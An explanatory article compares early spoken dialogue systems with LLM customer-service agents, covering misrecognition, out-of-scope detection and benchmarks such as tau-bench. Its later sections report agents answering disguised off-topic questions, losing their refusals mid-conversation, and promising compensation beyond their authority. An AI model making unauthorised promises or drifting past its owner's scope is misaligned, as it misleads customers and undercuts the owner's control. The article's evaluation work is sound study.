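# What spoken dialogue systems teach about limiting the scope of LLM agents

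## How spoken dialogue systems and LLM agents work

A spoken dialogue system is a program that carries out a task by talking with a user, usually over the telephone. From the 1990s on, companies and laboratories built these systems to give out train times, take payments, book rooms and send callers to the right department. An LLM agent can do the same jobs but works very differently. It is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) that pursues a task over several steps and can use other software as well as write or speak.

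The scope of a spoken dialogue system or an LLM agent is the requests its owner wants it to handle and the actions its owner wants it to take. The older dialogue systems had much of their scope built in, because they could do only what somebody had programmed them to do. The owner of an LLM agent has to add most of the limits. To see the difference, suppose a caller asks each kind of system to book a morning flight from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday.

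### One booking in a spoken dialogue system

McTear, in *Spoken Dialogue Technology* (2002), divides the older design into a chain of components. A speech recogniser converts the caller's speech into words, and a language-understanding component then works out what the words mean for the task. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook chapter *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a request to see flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday morning. The component identifies the subject as air travel and the goal as seeing flights, then picks out the origin, destination, day and time. These last four are "slots", the blanks in a form that the system has to fill before it can act. In the simplest systems, a programmer writes rules to extract this information, so that "wake me" or "set an alarm" opens the form for an alarm clock. Most systems instead learn to extract it from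 sentences that people have labelled.

The dialogue manager selects the system's next action. It looks for a blank in the form and plays the question for it, such as "From what city are you leaving?" Once the form is full, the manager queries the airline's database. The database returns the matching flights, a response generator inserts their times into a prepared sentence, and a speech synthesiser reads the sentence to the caller. If the caller accepts a flight, the manager sends a booking command, which a programmer also wrote in advance for that point in the call.

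In a finite-state system, the dialogue manager leads the caller through a fixed series of steps. Each step has a question, a short list of acceptable answers, and a rule for which step follows. According to McTear, most commercial systems in 2002 worked this way. The design makes speech recognition much easier, because distinguishing a few dozen city names is simpler than recognising anything a caller might say. Problems arise when callers give more information than a step allows for. On a demonstration banking line from the speech company Nuance, one caller answered a question about the amount of a bill with "One hundred pounds next Monday". The system interpreted "next Monday" as sixty-one pence, asked for the date anyway, and gave the amount as one hundred pounds and sixty-one pence in its closing summary. McTear chose the example to show the design's weaknesses and adds that a finished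 product would have dealt with them.

A form-filling system, also called frame-based, lets the caller supply the details in any order. Philips built one that gave train times between 1,200 German cities. If the system asks for the destination and the caller gives the city, the day and the hour, it fills all three slots and then asks for whatever is still missing. This is more comfortable to use, but the system can still take in only what its form has slots for, so it can't process a question about lost luggage.

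McTear's third class, "agent-based" systems, consists of programs that reasoned explicitly about goals and beliefs. The Circuit-Fix-It Shop, for instance, helped a user repair an electronic circuit by treating the repair as a logical proof and asking the user for each fact the proof lacked. The name "agent-based" can mislead a present-day reader because these systems contain no language model.

### Confidence, misunderstanding and grounding

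Every later step depends on words that the recogniser may have got wrong. A recogniser looks for the word string W that is most probable given the sound O, and by Bayes' rule that probability is

P(W | O) = P(O | W) × P(W) / P(O)

Here P(O | W) measures how well the sound fits the words, and P(W) measures how likely people are to say those words in that order. The last term, P(O), is the same for every candidate, so recognisers usually leave it out when they rank candidates. Skantze explains in *Miscommunication and error handling* (2007) that, without P(O), the remaining product shows which candidate is best but gives no absolute measure of whether that candidate is right. For example, a recogniser can find a best candidate even when the sound is a cough.

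Designers therefore estimate a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely an interpretation is to be right. They do this by approximating P(O) or by combining clues such as how the rival candidates compare. The simplest way to use the score is to set a threshold and reject any interpretation that scores below it. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but rejects more correct interpretations. In one set of data that Skantze plots, the total number of mistakes of both kinds is lowest at a threshold of about 0.42. But the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, so that threshold is not the best setting.

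A non-understanding occurs when the system rejects its interpretation of what the caller said or never forms one. The system can react at once. If the recogniser makes nothing of the word "Boston", for example, the origin stays blank, the system asks for the city again, and the caller loses a few seconds. If the recogniser turns "Boston" into "Austin", the result is a misunderstanding. The form looks complete, the query runs normally, and no component detects a problem. The error comes to light only if the caller notices it, perhaps after paying for a ticket from the wrong city, and some misunderstandings are never detected. According to Skantze, non-understandings lead to repetition and slow progress, while misunderstandings lead to wrong actions and to false assumptions that are hard to repair.

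Non-understandings also cause problems, because callers tend to over-articulate when they repeat themselves, and many recognisers handled such speech badly. Levow, in a 1998 study that Skantze cites, found that the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an incorrect one. Still, a caller who has to keep repeating themselves at least knows that the system has failed.

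People face the same problem when they talk to each other, and they solve it by grounding, in which each speaker gives the other evidence of what they have understood until both can take it as settled. The psychologist Herbert Clark, on whom Skantze draws, adds that it only needs to be settled well enough for their purpose. How much evidence people want depends on how uncertain they are, how serious a mistake would be, and how much effort the check takes. A travel agent repeats the destination back to a customer because a ticket to the wrong city is expensive, but the customer usually doesn't repeat the agent's first name, because getting it wrong would matter little.

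Dialogue systems copied this with two kinds of check. An explicit confirmation is a question that only tests an interpretation ("Is that correct?"). An implicit confirmation includes the interpretation in the next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?", and leaves it to the caller to object. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme that compares the confidence score with three thresholds. The system rejects the utterance if the score is below the lowest threshold, confirms explicitly between the lowest and the middle, confirms implicitly between the middle and the highest, and carries on without confirming above the highest. Skantze notes that designers mostly set such thresholds by hand and kept them fixed for the whole call. A fixed threshold accounts for uncertainty but not for how serious a particular mistake would be, which is the other half of Clark's point.

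A confirmation also catches errors only if the caller listens. In another dialogue McTear prints from the Nuance line, the caller asks to pay £125.57, the system reads back £155.57, and the caller says yes. McTear doesn't comment on the discrepancy, which may be only an error in the transcript, but a misunderstanding that the caller failed to catch would look the same.

### From call routers to LLM agents on the phone

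The form with slots goes back to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Jurafsky and Martin credit GUS with the design that dominated the industry for over thirty years. Large working telephone systems arrived in the 1990s as speech recognition improved. AT&T's How May I Help You sorted callers by what they said in their own words, and a timetable service from Philips became an official part of Swiss Rail's information service in 1996. McTear reports that over 80% of the people who used the Swiss service rated it "excellent". Researchers later studied systems such as Microsoft's VoiceDialer, which connected callers to people in the company, and RoomLine, which booked meeting rooms.

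Around 2010, Apple's Siri brought the GUS design to mobile phones. Microsoft's Cortana, Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa followed, and the last two brought it into people's homes. *Spoken Conversational Agents with Large Language Models* (Yang, Stolcke and Heck, 2025) lists the techniques behind these assistants, which still include detecting the user's intent and filling slots, now with neural networks. Developers have since turned to LLMs to widen what such assistants can understand.

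Next, in August 2025, OpenAI made a speech-to-speech model generally available to developers, with support for phone calls, according to its *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025). By November 2026 *μ-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that deal with several users in one conversation, had tested four commercial voice models on tasks that required them to operate other software: GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live, Grok Voice 3.0 and ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0. At least one large company has been careful about which calls it gives to a voice agent. Virgin Media O2, a British telecoms company, announced in September 2026 that it would gradually introduce one for selected broadband faults, according to EconoTimes' *Virgin Media O2 Begins Gradual AI Voice Agent Rollout for Broadband Calls* (2026). Those calls are a small share of its call volume,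 and customers can still reach a human adviser.

### The same booking in an LLM agent

Virgin Media O2 developed its agent with Sierra, whose researchers have also published two widely used tests for customer-service agents. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended it. Both include an imaginary airline with a database of 500 users and 300 flights, and a second language model plays the customer. The set-up is simpler than a real airline's, but it shows all the parts.

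The agent's model first receives written instructions to act as a customer service agent and follow a policy, which for the airline is 167 lines of ordinary English. It also receives a list of tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same airline, names fourteen of them, including ones to search for direct flights, book or cancel a reservation, send a travel certificate and transfer the customer to a human. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that makes other software do something.

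Now the caller asks for the Tuesday morning flight. At each turn the model can either send a message or make a tool call. The policy requires a user ID before any booking, so the model should first send a message asking for it. With the ID, the model can call one tool to look up the customer's profile and then another to search for flights from Boston to San Francisco on that date. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation as text, which the model reads along with everything that came before. The model and the caller then exchange messages to settle the passengers' names and dates of birth, the bags, the insurance and the payment method. The policy then requires the agent to list the booking details and get an explicit "yes". The model should call the booking tool, which changes the database, only after that.

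At every turn in this exchange, the model chooses the next step based on the policy and the conversation so far, rather than following a form or flowchart.

An agent that works by telephone must also process and produce speech. Designers can put a speech recogniser before the model and a synthesiser after it, much as in the older chain. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMind*, contrast this with end-to-end models, which take in and produce sound directly. Their own system is end-to-end, and its actions are still spoken replies and tool calls, with the results fed back to the model. An end-to-end model has no separate recogniser, so designers have no recogniser score for which to set a rejection threshold. They put checks for misrecognised speech in the written instructions instead. For example, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, instructed their agents to have customers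 spell names and email addresses letter by letter, and to ask for the spelling again if the identity check failed.

Voice agents still did worse than text agents. Ray and colleagues ran 278 simulated customer-service tasks with voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents completed 31 to 51% of the tasks with clean audio, and 26 to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85%. These figures date from the start of 2026, and all three companies have since released newer voice models. The older problem is still recognisable, though. One failure the researchers set out to capture is an agent that mishears a customer's name, fails the identity check, and then has to piece the name together from letters spread over several turns.

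### Subjects, actions and promises

A classic spoken dialogue system could take only the actions its programmers had listed, at the points they had chosen, and speak only the sentences they had written. Some later systems composed their sentences with a trained model, but Jurafsky and Martin say that most commercial assistants used pre-written questions until quite recently. An LLM agent can say anything and do whatever its tools allow, in any order and at any time.

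"Scope" therefore covers three limits: which subjects a system discusses, which actions it takes, and which promises it makes. The older design never had to separate them, because the flight line could use only the sentences and commands its developers had written. They had not written a sentence about the weather, a command to refund a used ticket, or an offer of compensation, so the system could produce none of these. It could still misunderstand a caller and book the wrong flight, but it could not offer a new kind of service.

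Only the instructions keep an LLM agent on its subject. The airline policy lists bookings, changes, cancellations, refunds and compensation, and forbids subjective recommendations, but the underlying model can discuss medicine or football just as fluently.

Actions are limited more strictly, because an agent without a refund tool cannot issue a refund. For the actions an agent can take, the software enforces some rules and leaves others to the model. In Yao and colleagues' airline, a booking fails with an error message if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. The software does not check the baggage allowance, so the model has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for and enter the number itself. The policy that Barres and colleagues print warns that the software does not check the cancellation rules and that the agent must do so before making the tool call.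 A simple filter on tool calls could not enforce all the remaining rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them (67%) cannot be verified from the contents of a tool call alone. Whether the customer really said "yes" is one of these, since the answer is in the conversation.

Limits on promises are the weakest, because a model can make a promise without using a tool. The airline allows a certificate of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight, but only for certain customers who ask, and only after the agent has confirmed the facts. A model that offers an angry caller $500 has exceeded its authority (what the organisation has allowed it to decide, promise or do) before any software can block the offer. Under the same policy, even a human agent cannot change the number of passengers on a reservation, so a model that tells a caller "a colleague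 will add your friend" has promised something nobody can deliver. Tests can also miss such promises. Yao and colleagues score an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking its messages for required facts, so an extra promise that never reaches the database doesn't change the score.

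## How earlier systems recognised requests they could not handle

Callers could not tell what a spoken dialogue system could handle, so they often made requests outside its scope. When a request failed, the right reply depended on the reason, because a caller should try again if the system had misheard, but rephrasing a request it could not handle would only waste time.

### Where understanding errors came from

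Bohus and Rudnicky's *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005) sorts understanding errors by the stage at which communication broke down. Its examples come from RoomLine, a system that handled bookings for 13 conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University.

An out-of-domain request is on a subject outside the system's field, such as a question about the weather put to RoomLine, a system for booking rooms. An out-of-application-scope request is on the right subject but needs a function the system lacks. RoomLine, for example, had no information on whether a room had windows. An out-of-grammar request is for something the system can do, but its wording is not in the system's grammar, the set of phrasings it can interpret. RoomLine accepted "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation".

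Errors can also arise when nothing is wrong with the request. In a recognition error, the caller says "Thursday morning" and the recogniser produces "Friday morning". In an end-pointing error, the component that detects where speech starts and stops cuts the caller off or passes on an empty recording. A better recogniser would get the day right, but the system still couldn't answer the question about windows, even with a perfect one.

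Bohus and Rudnicky measured how often these errors happened by asking 46 people, mostly students and staff, to book rooms by phone. Each attempted up to ten set tasks, which produced 449 sessions and 8,278 user turns. RoomLine failed to interpret 17.0% of the turns (non-understandings) and misinterpreted another 13.5% (misunderstandings). Native speakers of English completed 85.2% of their tasks, compared with 44.1% for non-native speakers. Much of that gap probably comes from the speech recogniser, which had a word error rate of 19.6% for native speakers and 39.5% for non-native speakers.

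*Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) later compared the causes of error in RoomLine with those in Let's Go!, a telephone system that gave bus times in Pittsburgh. The comparison covers 226 of the RoomLine sessions and 186 Let's Go! calls.

| Cause | RoomLine non-understandings | RoomLine misunderstandings | Let's Go! non-understandings | Let's Go! misunderstandings |
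|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain or out of application scope | 16.8% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Out of grammar | 15.3% | 6.1% | 11.3% | 6.3% |
| Recognition error | 62.2% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 73.5% |
| End-pointing error | 5.7% | 2.7% | 19.3% | 9.5% |

Recognition caused most of the problems in both systems. The first-row figures are similar for the two, but they cover very different kinds of request. In RoomLine, almost none of those requests were out of domain. About half asked for booking functions that did not exist, such as "I need a room for Monday or Tuesday", because the system could not handle "or". The rest were attempts to steer the conversation, such as "go back!" or "You got the wrong day!". Participants were working through tasks designed around RoomLine's functions, so they had little reason to ask about anything else.

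Let's Go! took calls from the public on the transport authority's customer service line outside business hours. In the first row, 65% of its utterances were out of domain. In many of these, callers were making passing remarks, venting frustration or talking to somebody beside them rather than requesting anything. Most of the rest concerned routes and stops that the system did not cover. Anyone who had studied only RoomLine would have concluded that out-of-domain speech was hardly worth planning for.

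Bohus also examined the requests that failed because they were outside RoomLine's functions. Of these, 57.6% led to non-understandings, so the system could at least react. The other 42.4% led to misunderstandings, in which RoomLine extracted a wrong meaning from the request and carried on.

### What RoomLine did after a non-understanding

RoomLine had ten ways of responding when it could not interpret a turn. For about half of the participants, it chose among them at random, which let Bohus and Rudnicky compare the responses fairly. They counted a recovery whenever the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

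| Response | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Move on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Explain the state of the booking and list possible answers | 58.5% |
| List possible answers | 56.5% |
| Repeat the question | 49.2% |
| Explain the question and list possible answers | 48.6% |
| Ask the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Ask the question again at greater length | 37.7% |
| Say only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
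| Ask the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stay silent | 31.2% |

The differences among the top three are too small to be statistically reliable, but all three did clearly better than the bottom four. When moving on, for example, RoomLine stopped asking whether the caller wanted a small or a large room and proposed a room instead. Bohus and Rudnicky suggest that this worked because one error makes the next more likely, as Levow had also found, and a new question interrupts the series of errors.

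Callers may not get what they asked for even when the recovery rate is high. Suppose a caller asks about windows and RoomLine responds by proposing a room. If RoomLine understands the caller's reply, the exchange counts as a recovery, even though the question about windows was never answered. Moving on is a good way to rescue a booking, but it doesn't tell callers that their request was out of scope.

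Help messages could inform callers of a system's limits, but RoomLine's listed only the acceptable answers to the current question. The researchers had told callers that they could say "Help" at any time, but callers did so in only 7 of 226 sessions. None of them discovered commands such as "what can you do?". Bohus and Rudnicky concluded that systems needed to do more to inform callers of their limits, but did not specify how.

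For the remaining participants, Bohus listened to the call live and had one or two seconds to choose the response. Task success among non-native speakers was 57.4% when Bohus chose, against 31.6% when the choice was random. Native speakers succeeded 85.2% of the time either way. The study had only twelve non-native speakers in total, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Asking the caller to repeat improved most clearly, with its recovery rate rising from 33.7% to 53.0%. Repeating helps if a door slammed during the first attempt, but not if the caller used a phrase missing from the grammar. Bohus could hear which had happened, but RoomLine had no way to detect it. The experiment therefore shows that better choices existed, but not that a system could make them without human help.

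Bohus then tried to automate the choice of recovery response on the live Let's Go! line. The system estimated each response's chance of success from clues such as the point reached in the call and the share of earlier turns that had failed. He retrained it every day on the previous night's calls. The recovery rate rose from 34.2% in the two weeks before training began to 38.9% in the last two weeks of the six-week trial, but most recovery attempts still failed.

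### Detecting an out-of-domain request

Lane, Kawahara and colleagues (2007) report in *Out-of-Domain Utterance Detection Using Classification Confidences of Multiple Topics* that around 20% of calls to two early call routers, AT&T's How May I Help You and OASIS, were out of domain, meaning that they fit none of the router's destinations. The routers passed these calls to a human operator. At that rate, designers need to plan for out-of-domain calls.

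Lane and colleagues designed a detector that learns only from requests the system can handle. They gave three reasons for not training a classifier on examples of requests it can't handle. Developers usually need a working system before they can collect realistic examples, no collection covers everything a person might ask, and examples from one system are of little use for another. They first tested the detector on a phrasebook system that translated travellers' spoken Japanese into English and covered eleven topics.

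The speech recogniser produces its ten best guesses at what the speaker said. For each guess, the detector records which words, word pairs and word triplets occur. A separate classifier for each topic then gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that the sentence belongs to that topic. The detector averages these confidences over the ten guesses, giving more weight to the more probable ones. This leaves one confidence per topic, C₁ to C_M, and the detector accepts the sentence as in-domain if

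λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + … + λ_M C_M ≥ φ

Here each λ is a weight for one topic and φ is the threshold. The weights matter because, if unrelated sentences often resemble one topic, a high confidence for that topic may be weaker evidence that the system can handle the request than a high confidence for another.

Developers normally need out-of-domain sentences to find good weights. Lane and colleagues did without them by treating each known topic in turn as unknown. When the topic is air travel, for example, the training procedure drops the air-travel term from the sum. It then adjusts the remaining weights so that air-travel sentences tend to fall below the threshold and sentences on the other topics above it. After repeating this for every topic, the procedure averages the weights from all the rounds.

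The researchers compared this detector with a simpler one that used only the highest topic confidence. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of in-domain sentences wrongly rejected equals the share of out-of-domain sentences wrongly accepted. On recognised speech, the new detector lowered this rate from 19.9% to 11.8%. On exact transcripts, it did about as well as a version trained with real out-of-domain examples.

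Requests close to the system's own subject were harder to recognise as unsupported. In a second test, the researchers removed shopping from the supported topics and used shopping sentences as the unknown requests. Shopping abroad is still part of travel, so these resemble Bohus and Rudnicky's out-of-application-scope requests. The equal error rate was 22.7%, almost twice that of the first test. A question about the price of a coat shares more words with a travel phrasebook than a question about football does.

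Natural conversation caused a different problem, because people's sentences often fall between topics. Lane and colleagues give the example of a traveller who asks for the best way to get to a hotel in town. The two highest topic confidences are 33% for "airport" and 2% for "transit", so the request looks doubtful although the system can handle it. The researchers therefore merged topics that their classifiers tended to confuse and trained further classifiers on the merged groups. One merged topic gives the hotel question a confidence of 92%, which is strong evidence that it is in-domain even though its exact topic is unclear. In a system for interpreting between Japanese and English speakers, merging topics cut the equal error rate on recognised Japanese speech from 28.3% to 20.9%.

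Lane and colleagues also tried the detector on a small set of real conversations, 12 of them out of domain and 139 in-domain. It rejected all 12 out-of-domain conversations within the first three utterances, but it accepted only 86% of the in-domain ones, turning away about 19 that the system could have handled.

### What a wrong rejection costs

Most systems had no separate detector for unknown requests. They relied on the rejection threshold, which applies to any low score regardless of its cause. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances (wrong interpretations that score above it) but increases false rejections (correct ones that score below it).

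RoomLine used a rejection threshold of 0.3, and about 40% of the utterances it rejected were ones it had understood correctly. Designers had little guidance for choosing a better threshold. The manual for Nuance's speech recogniser, which Bohus reproduces, gave a default of 45 on a scale of 100 and strongly recommended not changing it. Another rule of thumb was to treat a misunderstanding as twice as bad as a rejection.

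In *Modeling the cost of misunderstanding errors in the CMU Communicator dialog system* (2001), Bohus and Rudnicky set out to measure how much errors in understanding harmed dialogues with a system that planned air travel. Their full account, *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation in the CMU Communicator* (2002), covers 134 dialogues. For each dialogue, they counted the pieces of information that the system got right per turn and subtracted those it got wrong. They then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered this measure of efficiency.

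On this scale, accepting a wrong interpretation did 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (2.12 against 1.33). The 2.12 figure applies only when the misheard utterance contained something the system could use. When it contained nothing usable, the harm was only 0.48, because the system then told the caller that it had not understood. In an earlier version of the model, which combined the two kinds of false acceptance, false acceptances and false rejections were almost equally harmful, at 1.46 and 1.44.

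The total cost hardly changed as the threshold rose from 0, where the system accepts everything, to 0.5, even though a ratio of 1.6 seems to call for a strict threshold. This is partly because even a correct rejection costs 0.56, since the caller has to repeat the sentence. Rejecting a wrong interpretation with usable content therefore saves 2.12 − 0.56 = 1.56, while each false rejection costs 1.33. A threshold raises the total cost once it rejects more than about 1.2 good interpretations for every bad one. Bohus and Rudnicky attribute the result to the design of the Communicator, which made few errors and let callers easily overwrite them.

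In RoomLine, they used task success as the measure instead. The model that Bohus and Rudnicky fitted to its dialogues was

log(P / (1 − P)) = 5.28 − 7.41 N − 16.62 M

where P is the probability of completing the task, N is the share of turns that ended in non-understandings, and M is the share that ended in misunderstandings. The second cost is 2.24 times the first, close to the rule of thumb. With both shares at 10%, the model gives a 95% chance of success. Doubling the non-understandings to 20% lowers it to 89%, while doubling the misunderstandings instead lowers it to 77%.

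These are averages over whole dialogues, but some questions matter more than others. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) therefore estimates the effects of errors separately for different points in a RoomLine call. The version that Bohus sets out in full has three groups: open questions such as "How may I help you?", yes-or-no questions, and questions about a particular detail such as the starting time. For details, accepting a wrong answer did more harm than accepting a right one did good, and the best threshold was 0.61. For open questions and yes-or-no questions, the best threshold was zero, which means the system should have accepted every answer.

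For yes-or-no questions, any threshold up to about 0.6 gave similar results, because the recogniser was confident about most answers. But RoomLine had wrongly rejected 17.4% of answers to open questions, compared with about 2% elsewhere. Bohus traces this to the data used to train the model that scored confidence. Callers to an earlier version had liked to test its limits, and their long sentences were usually out of scope, so the model learned to give long sentences low scores. The study's participants also gave long answers to open questions, but most of these were ordinary booking requests that the system could handle.

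Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise task success from 82.75% to 87.16%, but he did not test them in the running system. The estimated harm from a wrong answer to an open question is imprecise and could be zero, although fitting the model to each half of the data gave the same best thresholds. More importantly, the participants made almost no out-of-domain requests. Accepting every answer to an open question may have been right for them, but it would be risky for a call router where one call in five is out of domain.

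A system could reject an utterance, act on it, or ask the caller to confirm its interpretation.

### Known and unknown requests in CLINC150

By the late 2010s, many developers built assistants with ready-made tools that learned to classify each request by its intent, meaning the action the user wants. The usual test sets contained only requests that belonged to one of the listed intents, so a classifier could score well without being tested on unsupported requests. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) filled this gap with a set of 23,700 short written requests, now known as CLINC150. Of these, 1,200 match none of the set's 150 intents, which span ten areas including banking, travel and cooking.

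Many of the unsupported requests are close to supported ones. For instance, the 150 intents cover sending a text to one's mother but not creating a contact for her. The researchers paid online workers to write all of the unsupported requests and then checked by hand that each was out of scope, which made the examples slow to collect.

They tried three ways of catching unsupported requests. The first trained the classifier with "out of scope" as a 151st category. The second set a threshold on the classifier's probability, much like the older rejection threshold. The third used one classifier to decide whether a request was in scope and another to identify the intent. They measured accuracy on the 150 known intents and recall on the unsupported requests, which is the share the system correctly flagged.

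BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of text, was the best at classifying known intents. With an extra category and 100 out-of-scope training examples, it identified 96.9% of known intents correctly but caught only 40.3% of unsupported requests. It caught 52.3% with a threshold, and 59.2% with an extra category and 250 training examples. Rasa, a developers' toolkit, caught the most unsupported requests of any system, at 66.0%, and identified 90.9% of known intents correctly. Google's DialogFlow, a commercial tool for building assistants, identified 91.7% of known intents correctly but caught only 14.0% of unsupported requests when it had 100 examples of them to learn from.

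Larson and colleagues chose recall because they considered missing an unsupported request worse than rejecting a supported one. If somebody asks a banking assistant for something it can't do and the classifier picks a supported intent anyway, the answer is completely wrong. After a needless "I can't help with that", the user only has to try again or learns what the system covers.

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models. They gave it the list of intents and the option of answering that a request was out of scope, but no training examples. It recognised 85.6% of the unsupported requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that they trained on the dataset. RoBERTa was more accurate on supported requests, at 96.0% compared with 89.2% for the language model.

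Part of that lost accuracy comes from false rejections. Rodrigues and Vas report a score that combines recall with the share of flagged requests that were out of scope. From this score and the recall, one can calculate that the language model wrongly flagged about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests in the test, while RoBERTa wrongly flagged only about 10. But the language model caught 275 more of the 1,000 unsupported requests, which makes the extra false rejections worthwhile if, as Larson and colleagues argue, a needless refusal does less harm than a wrong answer.

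## Keeping an LLM agent to its assigned subject

RoomLine failed on a question about the weather because it had no way to answer. An LLM agent can nearly always produce an answer, so its owner has to make it decline questions outside its assigned subject.

The owner of an LLM agent also loses a warning sign. When RoomLine could not interpret a request, it registered a non-understanding. An LLM agent that strays from its subject produces a fluent reply that looks much like a successful one.

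Owners have three main ways to keep an agent on its subject: written instructions, a separate classifier that screens each message, and a restriction to approved documents.

### Written instructions

The owner describes the agent's job in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the conversation begins. The model must apply this description each time it writes a reply, and no other component corrects the error if the model misclassifies a request.

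Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested how well this works with 21 agents, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each system prompt listed what the agent should answer and what it should refuse, with examples and a standard reply for anything else. The researchers sent every agent 50 questions on its own subject and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated ones. They then had another model reword the exam questions so that they appeared to belong to the agent's subject. These are the English results for six of the models:

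| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain out-of-domain questions refused | Disguised out-of-domain questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The three strongest models of 2025 followed their instructions well when the question was plain. But exam questions are an easy test because they have almost nothing to do with banking or appointments. A bank's customers are more likely to ask for a kind of loan the bank doesn't offer, and Lane's detector made almost twice as many errors on requests that close to its subject.

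Instructions can also become less effective during a conversation. Lei and colleagues let a human-resources agent answer one disguised out-of-domain question, then asked it undisguised ones. The refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% with Llama 3.3 but stayed above 99% with Mistral (24B).

### A separate classifier

A classifier can screen each message before the agent's model replies. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that reads the system prompt together with the user's message and predicts whether the message is outside the scope set by the prompt. A language model wrote the training examples, both on-topic and off-topic. Developers therefore don't need a working system before they can collect examples, which was one of the obstacles Lane and colleagues faced.

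This kind of classifier checks only the topic. For an airline, it would pass a request for a refund that the policy forbids, because refunds are on topic. Like the older detectors, it can also miss unsupported requests and block supported ones.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, measured both mistakes on 6,492 real messages to a commercial booking system. In their design, a small classifier first ranks the likely intents. A second component then scores how poorly the message fits the classifier's training data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the message goes to a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, which picks one of the three most likely intents or answers "out of scope".

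When the researchers sent every message to the language model, it caught 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, raised this to 69.8%. The researchers paired supported requests with intents that did not fit and labelled those pairs "out of scope", so they needed no real out-of-scope messages for training. Lane and colleagues had similarly treated known topics as unknown. But with or without fine-tuning, about half of the messages the model flagged as out of scope were requests the system could handle.

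These results are much worse than the 85.6% that Claude Haiku 4.5 caught on CLINC150. Llama 3.1-8B is an older, smaller model, and real customers' messages are probably harder to classify than the short requests that paid workers wrote for CLINC150.

### Approved documents

With retrieval, software searches documents that the owner has approved and adds the closest passages to the model's prompt. The owner instructs the model to answer only from those passages. Before the model writes anything, the search tests whether the documents contain something similar to the question.

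Passages similar to a question may not contain the answer. A search for the closest passages returns some even when none is relevant, just as a speech recogniser finds a best candidate for a cough. The model may then misread a passage as answering the question or answer from its training instead. The documents can also be out of date. Tech With RJ (2026), in *How to Build an AI Support Agent*, uses the example of an agent that confidently gives an old phone number to a customer whose card has been stolen.

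Tech With RJ, a software engineer, built an agent that answers support tickets for three companies, one of them Visa. Based on the retrieval scores and signals from the ticket, ordinary code passes the ticket to a person, sends a fixed refusal, or lets the model draft an answer. If the draft shares few words with the documents or the ticket is risky, two other models check the draft, and a third settles any disagreement.

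The code decides whether to answer before the model writes anything because, according to Tech With RJ, a model that has to both make that decision and write the answer tends to answer. The agent came 9th of 1,349 entries in a 24-hour programming contest, but the article does not measure this tendency. Tests of whole conversations give better evidence of it.

### Testing whole conversations

Sierra's τ-bench and its successors test whether an agent can complete a simulated customer's request while following the rules. In the telecoms part of τ²-Bench, the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through steps on a mobile phone. A later version, τ-Knowledge, has the agent work for a bank with roughly 700 internal documents. According to *FraudBench* (2026), even strong models have low success rates on τ-Knowledge.

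Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, a consistency score that measures the share of tasks an agent completes in all of k separate trials. It is much stricter than an average, since an agent with an independent 90% chance of success in each trial would succeed in all eight trials only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks in all eight trials.

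Average scores are now much higher. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) ran recent models three times on each task. On the English tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.3% for the airline, 81.3% for the shop and 85.1% for the telecoms company. On their corrected Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 averaged 90.7%, 84.5% and 99.4%, in the same order. The share of tasks completed in all three trials cannot be higher than these averages.

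Some of the remaining errors come from the test itself. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were impossible or had an arbitrary correct answer. In one kind of faulty task, the customer doesn't say which payment card to use, but the answer key accepts only one. The first version of the airline test had known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

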